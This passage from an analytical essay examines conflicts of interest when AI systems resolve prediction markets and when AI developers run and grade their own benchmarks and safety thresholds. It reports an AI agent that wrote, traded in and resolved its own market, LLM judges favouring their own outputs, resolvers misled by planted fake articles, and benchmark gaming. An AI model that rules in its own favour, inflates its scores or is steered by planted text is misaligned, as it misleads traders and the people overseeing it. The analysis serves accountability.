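The operator may also have bets of its own. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes how the company behind the Bosse system planned a portfolio of bets based on its AI forecasts. The plan included a $4,167 bet on OpenAI having the top-ranked AI model that year. Kalshi settles those contracts, so FutureSearch can't rule on its own bets. If it used its AI resolver on markets where it held positions, it would have the same conflict as Ruth, even though the resolver had no stake in the outcome.

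An operator with a stake could profit from a model's inconsistency. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek's three runs gave different answers on 12 per cent of the markets, and GPT-4o's did so on more than a third. Suppose a model answers YES to a doubtful question 40 per cent of the time. An operator who privately runs it up to five times, stopping at the first YES, will get one with probability

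1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

The operator could then publish that answer with genuine reasoning from the agreed model and prompt. To prevent this, Hall's scheme would also have to fix the number of runs, when they take place, and how the system combines them.

### An agent that bet on its own market

A model that also trades can have a stake of its own. In early 2026, an AI agent called Terminator2 created the Manifold market *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio*. It asked whether any AI agent would earn more than 10 per cent by the end of the year. To qualify, an agent had to make its own betting decisions and hold at least ten positions.

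Terminator2 ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and held 12 positions on Manifold, so its own trading could make its question resolve YES. It disclosed that it had "skin in the game", bought 10 mana of YES, and said it would resolve the market based on "credible evidence". The agent was therefore the question's author, resolver and possible subject, as well as a trader in the market. The agent said its human operator provided infrastructure and occasional direction.

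The bet was tiny, as 10 mana at the opening price of 45 per cent would have earned a profit of about 12. But a program set up to increase its balance could favour its own positions much as a person would, whether or not it cares about money. The agent's trading record was also at stake, since a good result would advertise what such agents can do.

One exchange gives limited evidence about how Terminator2 used its power as resolver. A trader asked whether another bot, Dagonet, had already met the conditions. Saying yes would have let Terminator2 collect on its YES shares. Instead, it replied that it needed proof that Dagonet's gains came from trading, not loans or bonuses, and that no human was directing the bets. Manifold's AI tool then added these requirements to the criteria. The stricter standard worked against Terminator2's position, although the agent still had to decide what counted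 as proof.

By June, Accrue listed the market as resolved, with a last price of 94 per cent. The listing doesn't show the outcome or who recorded it. Nobody could have confirmed a NO before the end of the year, so the market presumably resolved YES unless a moderator annulled it. The same listing includes markets on how many followers Terminator2 would have and whether anyone could trick it into sending them 1,000 mana. In those markets, the agent could influence the event as well as the ruling.

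Terminator2's page of "costly lessons" describes the problem from the trader's side. Terminator2 had bet 960 mana on ten answers in another creator's market before noticing that all ten depended on that creator's judgement. It now bets at most 300 mana per market.

Another of its lessons is that false articles can mislead resolvers that search the web. Its search agents repeatedly reported that unreleased AI models had launched, because they had found convincing AI-generated articles about them. Those articles may have had nothing to do with betting, but a trader with a large position could plant one. Hall gives the example of a market that relied on an online map of the war in Ukraine, which somebody allegedly edited to change how the market resolved.

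Hall's main defence is to have the model consult several independent sources, since planting a story in a major newspaper is hard. However, publishing the model and prompt in advance also helps an attacker, who can test fake articles privately until one produces the desired answer. An operator could keep some of the search settings secret until resolution, but traders would then know less about how their bets will settle.

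### One model in several roles

A model that doesn't trade can still resolve questions it has forecast. Gemini 3 Pro was the best forecaster in the study by Bosse and colleagues, with a Brier score of 0.134 compared with 0.149 for GPT-5, but Gemini agents had recorded most of the outcomes used to calculate both scores. If Gemini misread a question in the same way when forecasting and resolving it, it would get credit for an error.

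This probably explains little of its lead. If two forecasts differ by *d*, recording the wrong outcome changes the gap between their Brier scores on that question by 2*d*. In the expert's sample, the system had confused YES and NO on 2 per cent of the questions. At that rate, Gemini's entire lead of 0.015 could come from these errors only if every one helped Gemini and the two models' forecasts differed on those questions by an average of

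0.015 / (2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.38

One of the two errors in the sample was a false YES and the other was a false NO. With so few errors, the true error rate could be higher. Having another company's model resolve the whole set would be a better check.

Researchers have found a more general bias, called self-preference, when models grade written answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines it as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may also rank its own answer first when that answer is the best.

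*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own answer to a medical question with how other models rank the same answer. Every model tested ranked its own answers higher than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements. The models showed this preference without being told which model had written each answer, and telling them slightly reduced it, so hiding the names is not a reliable remedy.

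These results don't transfer directly to resolution, because a resolver has to establish whether something happened rather than rank medical answers by quality, and the county's notice isn't the model's own writing. Self-preference is more likely to matter if the resolver sees its own earlier forecast or applies criteria it wrote. A model that wrote "reopen to cars" with one lane in mind would probably read the phrase the same way when forecasting and resolving. Its forecasts would then look better than those of a model that read the phrase differently but just as reasonably.

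Researchers could test for self-resolution bias by having several models each resolve the same questions, then scoring every model's forecasts against each set of resolutions. If models regularly scored better under their own resolutions than under the other models', that would be evidence of the bias. None of the three resolution studies did this.

Some developers already use AI both to write questions and to resolve them. Chainlink's *AgentBet* describes a project that uses Gemini to find topics and create markets every six hours. AI agents then trade in these markets and settle them. The developers present this as a way to remove human bias. But if one model does several of these jobs, its interpretation of an ambiguous question could affect the wording, the price and the outcome, with little disagreement to reveal a mistake.

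### When other models learn the errors

A flawed AI resolver can make the same mistake on thousands of questions, while a careless Manifold creator can resolve only a handful of markets wrongly. Researchers may then use the recorded outcomes to test or train other models, and they don't always treat such data with caution. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Polymarket questions to avoid relying on AI judges, and describes their resolution as "independent of any judge, curator, or evaluator". But when a market is disputed, UMA's voters judge the outcome, and some of them have bet on it.

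Training can turn a resolver's habit into a forecaster's belief. Suppose a type of event has a true chance *q* of happening, and the resolver misses a share *m* of the cases in which it does happen, recording them as NO. A forecaster trained to minimise its Brier score on the recorded outcomes will learn to predict

*q*(1 − *m*)

If 30 per cent of questions should resolve YES (*q* = 0.30) and the resolver wrongly records 20 per cent of those as NO (*m* = 0.20), then 24 per cent will be recorded as YES. A forecaster that gives these questions a probability of 24 per cent would look perfectly calibrated and would score better than one that gives the true 30 per cent. False YESes would raise the recorded share, but if a resolver treats missing evidence as a NO, most of its errors will be false NOs.

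### Checking an AI resolver

Using a different model family for resolution is the simplest safeguard against a model grading its own forecasts. It can also catch weaknesses that copies of one model share. All five annulments in the Bosse study came from Opus, even though it saw only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. If it had also reviewed the other 1,368, it might have found the two annulments that the Gemini agents missed.

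But Kota's three models came from different companies and still made many of the same errors. Models with different names may also share a base model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found signs of favouritism among models based on Qwen. Nine of the 12 scores that one of them gave another were more favourable than expected. Whoever chooses an independent resolver should check what it is built on. The resolver should also do its own searches, since no model could have found Glen Powell's name in ten articles that didn't mention him.

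Published reasoning lets outsiders retrace a ruling. Bosse and colleagues told their resolver to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question, and to include links and the exact searches it had used. It also had to list possible weaknesses, which anyone who doubts the ruling can check first. They told it that its score would depend partly on how easy its mistakes were to spot.

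Kota cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. A human reviewer should therefore reach a verdict before reading the model's argument. The prompt also required an extremely literal reading of the criteria, which limits the resolver's discretion but helps an author who has noticed an odd clause in them.

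A human audit of a random sample is the best way to estimate how often the resolver is wrong, as long as the sample includes unanimous answers. But audits are slow. The Bosse audit took about 22 hours, at 13 minutes a question, and still left a range of 1.6 to 9.8 per cent for the error rate. Estimating an error rate of 5 per cent to within about 2 points would take roughly 460 questions, or 100 hours. To detect bias as well as carelessness, auditors would need to compare the direction of the errors with the operator's positions or preferred results.

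An audit of 100 of the 1,499 questions has only a 7 per cent chance of finding any particular error. Appeals are better for correcting individual rulings, because the people who lose by a mistake often know where the missing evidence is. Anyone who had bet on Glen Powell and watched the episode could have supplied it. Losing traders will also appeal against correct rulings, so the process needs a way to discourage weak claims, and someone with no position in the market to decide the appeals.

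Appeals work less well when nobody has money on the answer. In an AI benchmark, a wrong resolution may slightly lower one model's score and raise another's without anyone noticing, so the operator has to audit for errors instead of waiting for complaints.

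## AI developers who write and grade their own tests

An AI company usually publishes test scores when it releases a new model. For many of those scores, the company chose the test, ran it on its own computers and decided which answers counted as correct. It also wrote some of the tests. The company has the same conflict of interest as a contractor who writes a forecasting question about its own bridge repair, then inspects the work and resolves the question.

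### How the parts correspond

Most of these tests are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Their parts match those of a forecasting question fairly closely.

| Forecasting question | AI test | How it can favour the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution criteria | Tasks and grading rubric | The rubric rewards what the developer's model already does well |
| Clarification | A changed test or scoring set-up | The developer's model gets more attempts, tools or computing time |
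| Annulment | Dropped tasks | Tasks the model would fail leave the average |
| Position | Commercial interest | A better score sells the product |
| Dispute | An independent rerun | Few people have the money or access to attempt one |

The score that serves a developer's commercial interest depends on what the test measures. A developer wants a high score on a test of ability, but it usually wants a low one on a test of danger, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because a high score there may mean delaying the release or paying for safeguards.

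An event such as the county opening its single lane happens once, but anyone with the tasks and access to the model can rerun a public benchmark and compare the results. However, hardly anyone earns money by doing so. A Polymarket trader with 5,000 YES shares stands to receive $5,000 if a wrong NO is overturned. A researcher who shows that a model should have scored 60 per cent instead of 65 pays for the computing and gets a publication at best. Rival companies would benefit from exposing an inflated score, but they produce their own scores in much the same way.

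A developer can also influence what it is measuring. If it trains a model on the test's tasks, on purpose or because they have leaked onto the web, the model may get them right without being able to solve new ones. The score would be accurate but misleading. An independent grader wouldn't prevent this, because it is closer to tampering with an event than to misreporting it.

### FrontierMath and its funder

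The best-known dispute about access to a test's answers concerns FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which Benjamin Todd underestimated AI's performance. The research institute Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. Professional mathematicians wrote original problems for it, with answers that a program could check. At the time, the leading models solved less than 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25 per cent.

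At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper, but few people noticed. In January 2025 a LessWrong user pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred the institute from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for transparency. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch was also preparing a held-out set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

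The arrangement was a clear conflict of interest. OpenAI, which had the most to gain from a good score, had paid for the test and held most of the answers, and outsiders couldn't check its verbal promise not to train on the problems. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the promise. Held-out problems can help test whether it did, because a model that had learned the other answers should do worse on them.

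Epoch made that comparison in early 2026 on Tier 4, a harder set it had added the previous year. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch had held back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18 per cent) and 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50 per cent). Training on the answers would have produced the opposite pattern. This is better evidence than OpenAI's promise alone, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI kept the promise, because with so few problems, the held-out ones may have been easier.

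By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised Tier 4, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Memorised answers could hardly explain a score that high. Under the original split, a model that knew every answer OpenAI had seen but could solve nothing else would have scored 28 out of 48, or 58 per cent.

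The earlier o3 score is harder to judge. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10 per cent of the problems. OpenAI had tested a pre-release model, with more computing time and on an earlier selection of problems, so the lower score did not prove that OpenAI had exaggerated, although many readers thought it did. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure, close to Epoch's, for a set-up that used less computing time. The fairer complaint is that OpenAI made the high-compute score its headline result and then sold a different model under the same name.

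### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

A developer can also improve its score by taking a test many times and publishing the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused large companies of doing this on Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players.

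Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the site let some developers test unreleased models privately and withdraw the ones they didn't want listed. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

Private testing can raise a published rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each has a true rating of *R*, and chance in the voting gives each measured rating a standard error of *s*. A developer that publishes the best of *N* ratings can expect about

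*R* + *c*ₙ*s*

where *c*ₙ is the average value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. If the standard error were 10 points, 27 attempts would add 20 points to the rating without any improvement in the model. Singh and colleagues showed that chance alone could matter by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings 17 points apart, with several other companies' models between them.

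They also found that the companies with the most models on the site received the most data from it. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received data from about a fifth of all contests, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30 per cent. In one experiment, training on this kind of data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test.

LMArena disputed much of this. It said that private testing was open to every developer under a policy it had published in 2024, and that some companies got more tests because they submitted more models. It also objected that the training experiment had used an automated test rather than its users' votes. Most importantly, it said that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so any advantage from a lucky early score soon fades.

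The 20 points in the example came from luck and would disappear as votes came in, but if a developer makes 27 different models and voters really do prefer one of them, its advantage will last. That would be ordinary product development if the developer then released the same model. Meta instead advertised a rating of 1417, second on the leaderboard, for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, and released a different version to the public. When LMArena added the released version, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

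The Llama case is unusually good evidence because the site measured both versions the same way. It shows that the advertised rating didn't describe the product people could download, but it doesn't show how much other companies gained from private testing. To measure that, the site would have to publish how many variants each company tried and how they all scored.

### Dropped tasks and reruns

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that OpenAI helped to select, provides an example of annulment. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6 per cent on 477 of the tasks, because the other 23 wouldn't run on its computers. It added that counting those 23 as failures would give

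0.546 × 477 / 500 ≈ 52.1 per cent

In August 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 74.9 per cent for GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent, depending on how many of the other 23 tasks it would have solved. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the missing tasks to help its score, but including them could have changed which model ranked first.

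In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. Its staff had reviewed 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests for more than half of them. They had also found that leading models could recite some of the published solutions. Those are good reasons to retire a test, but the staff looked for faults mainly among tasks that a model had failed, much as Tetlock's experts looked for near misses mainly among their failed forecasts. A review of failures won't find cases where a faulty test passed bad work.

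Careful reruns are more common for smaller models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested models whose makers had reported gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning. They used the same software, prompts and settings for all of them and repeated every test with different random seeds. Many of the reported gains shrank or disappeared. One popular test had only 30 problems, so a single lucky answer raised a score by 3.3 percentage points, and a model's score typically varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds.

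This is a much fairer comparison than the one between OpenAI's and Epoch's tests of o3, and it shows that a developer can report a false improvement without dishonesty, by stopping after a good run. Most of the models came from university groups and small teams, so it doesn't show how far large companies' scores exceed independent ones.

### Benchmarks graded by the developer's own model

Some developers supply both the test and the model that grades the answers. OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of medical advice, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, such as whether a reply includes advice to seek emergency care for certain symptoms. OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 is used to grade each reply against the criteria. In the first results, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 60 per cent, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 with 54 and Google's Gemini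 2.5 Pro with 52.

OpenAI checked the grader, GPT-4.1, by having doctors judge some of the same replies. It measured their agreement using macro F1, which penalises both missed and mistaken approvals. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. In five of the test's seven subject areas, it agreed with doctors more than the average doctor agreed with other doctors.

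GPT-4.1 is therefore about as reliable as a doctor at this task. But the check measures only how often it errs, and doesn't show whether its errors favour OpenAI's models. AI judges tend to rate their own writing more highly, so GPT-4.1 may score replies from OpenAI's models higher than the doctors would, and replies from other companies' models lower. A bias of 3 points in each direction would account for o3's entire lead over Grok 3. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the doctors' judgements separately for each company's replies.

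In GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, the main graders were human experts, who compared AI models' work on tasks from 44 occupations with work by experienced professionals without being told which was which. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. The best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts rated at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 per cent of cases. OpenAI had designed and paid for a test on which a competitor came first, and it published the result. This is some evidence against the idea that developers only publish tests they win, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's other tests are unbiased.

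### A safety threshold as a self-resolved question

Several AI companies promise to take extra precautions once their models develop certain dangerous capabilities. Such a promise contains a forecasting question, which the company usually writes, interprets and resolves itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if two other conditions both hold. The company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without that help. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research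 instead of, for example, more staff or computing power, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, which multiplies the "effective" scale by 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the normal rate would multiply it by 9² = 81, and a year at 1.4 times the normal rate would multiply it by 9^1.4, or about 22.

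These criteria are more precise than "Will the US decline as a world power?", but they would still fail Tetlock's clairvoyant test. A clairvoyant could measure the pace of progress but would have to ask Anthropic what it expected, and what it would have expected without AI. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

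The criteria have also changed since the question opened. According to the revision log on its website, Anthropic (2026) first defined the pace as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to either progress or researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 the company clarified that it meant progress. The change honestly fixed an ambiguity, but it made the threshold harder to reach than under the other reading, because doubling researchers' output needn't double the rate of progress. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another update to the threshold since the previous report.

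Anthropic has sometimes resolved such questions against itself. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It also lengthened the required interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That may have been sensible, but Anthropic could make the change only because it both sets the criteria and judges whether it has met them.

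### METR's reviews of the evidence

The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's rulings on this subject several times. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had too few participants and answer options that weren't detailed enough, and it had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but that its own tests and the model's public record supported the conclusion.

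The missing answer was a small mistake, but it favoured Anthropic's conclusion. It also resembles how the AI resolvers in Kota's tests treated a lack of evidence as a NO. One mistake doesn't establish a bias. METR found this one only because Anthropic had shown it information that wasn't public.

In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by "less than a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

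In the policy's example, 1.97 times the normal rate would multiply the effective scale by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 at the threshold. "Less than a factor of 2" was true of the estimate but gave readers little idea of how close it was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. The ruling of "not met" was defensible, and METR's main complaint was about how Anthropic had described it.

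METR published that review on 5 November alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for 11 weeks. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

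Anthropic's main published measure is an index combining many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic adapted it from a public index by Epoch AI, and most of the benchmarks it added are its own, according to a notes page titled *epoch ai*. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 (also reported in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

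The estimate is too uncertain to settle a question whose answer changes at exactly 2, and two honest resolvers could easily disagree. If the interval's upper half follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2, before allowing for the choice of assumptions. METR's period of comparison also differs slightly from the baseline in Anthropic's policy, so 1.9 doesn't directly answer the policy's question.

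Outsiders can't examine most of the remaining evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could speed up competitors. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

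Anthropic's reason is persuasive in this case, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served. Readers now have to rely partly on METR's reputation where they would normally rely on published evidence.

### The ruling of November 2026

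Anthropic changed its answer between versions of its S-1, the document in which an American company has to describe its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

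A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document about its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But a reader who saw only the document about the model would have got the wrong idea. Zinner found no separate announcement of the change on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

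It makes sense to let developers rule on a safety threshold based on what they expect to happen. Ruth can wait until 30 June to see whether the bridge is open, but a warning about accelerating research is most useful before the acceleration is over. Benchmarks measure models that already exist, so if the rule required observation, the warning would always come late.

The disadvantage of basing a ruling on an expectation is that outsiders can't check it as they could an event. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw some of the forecasts but couldn't describe them. Others thought the company could have based its ruling on observation. Ajeya Cotra concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She works at METR but took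 no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version. A ruling based on observation would also have raised the questions of when the doubling began and whether Anthropic should have announced it in August.

Anthropic said that the threshold had been met, which draws attention to a serious danger just as the company is trying to sell shares. If developers always resolved questions in their own favour, it would presumably have said that the threshold hadn't been met. How strongly this counts as evidence against self-interest depends on how much the ruling harmed the company, and several things made it less harmful than it looks.

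Under the policy, meeting the threshold creates few new obligations. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and publish reports with outside review. It had already launched the security projects by April. The policy's stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had promised enough protection to keep risks acceptable whatever competitors did, so a ruling of "met" would have required more of the company.

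Investors may also have welcomed the news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI. Investors who share that view would see reaching the threshold as a sign of success. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks, because investors can sue over omissions. METR had also published its estimate of a doubling five days earlier, which would have made it harder to defend still reporting the threshold as "not met".

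None of this shows that Anthropic ruled for those reasons. It had promised to assess the threshold, and it may simply have done so. But a ruling is strong evidence of impartiality only if the resolver clearly stood to lose by it. It is hard to say which answer Anthropic's interests favoured, and *AI 2027* presented the same difficulty when its forecasters graded their own predictions.

### Why developers still run the tests

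Developers have good reason to test their own models, because they can do so before anyone outside has access, while they can still change the model or delay its release. A company may use a new model internally for weeks or months before the public sees it, and some models are never released. Outsiders who watch only releases would miss this internal use.

Developers also know how to get the best performance from their models, which is essential for a test of danger because a capable model can look harmless if the tester prompts it badly. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts. An outside group with less time and no knowledge of how the model was trained would find it even harder to get the model's best performance. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had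 access to the model for ten business days and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

An outside evaluation of this kind still depends on the developer's measurements. METR can spot inconsistencies, ask questions and compare the scores with those of earlier models, but it would struggle to detect a careful deception. For the acceleration study, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

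The developer usually has some control over publication too. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation. It could also redact any part of another review, which covered the August report's section on misaligned models, or veto its publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their own conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but an evaluator whose report had been vetoed might not be able to say so. Readers would see only the reviews that weren't vetoed, just as Metaculus's accuracy figures include only the questions that weren't annulled.

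METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, which removes one conflict. According to its home page, it does accept access and free computing from several AI companies. Bot Mutiny adds that METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had also discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, whereas Polymarket asks its voters for neither disclosure nor review.

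Other evaluators have a more direct conflict because AI developers pay them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and LMArena now sells evaluation services to the companies it ranks. Neither fact shows that a score was wrong, but an evaluator that needs developers as customers has a continuing reason to avoid upsetting them, whereas a bet on one question creates a conflict only until that question resolves.

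Anthropic's policy requires that at least one "disinterested" outside party review its reports once it meets the research threshold. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent its public mission, has had the power to approve the reviewer. This is better than letting management choose alone, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so Anthropic still has considerable influence over who reviews it.

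### Forecasting practices that carry over

Kurzweil's leniency in grading his own predictions could be measured only after other people graded them too. A developer could allow a similarly simple check by giving outsiders a random sample of its model's answers, mixed with competing models' answers and with the model names removed, and publishing the outsiders' grades beside its own. HealthBench already has doctors who could do this grading.

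Tetlock's findings about experts are a reason to review successes as carefully as failures. An auditor who examined 100 failed tasks and 100 passed ones could find errors in both directions. On a test of whether an AI model is dangerous, a one-sided review would mean investigating alarming results and accepting reassuring ones.

The Strategy market shows why developers should settle the scoring set-up in advance. A developer that chooses the number of attempts, the tools and the excluded tasks after seeing results can decide the outcome, as Polymarket could with its late note. The developer can avoid this by publishing those choices before the test. If something has to change, it can report the score under both the old and new rules, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1.

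Experience in forecasting gives less support for paying people to challenge scores. A reward would supply the missing counterparty, someone who gains by showing that a score is wrong. But it would also attract weak challenges, as rewards do on Polymarket, and rival companies would be especially likely to make them. Someone independent would still have to decide who was right.
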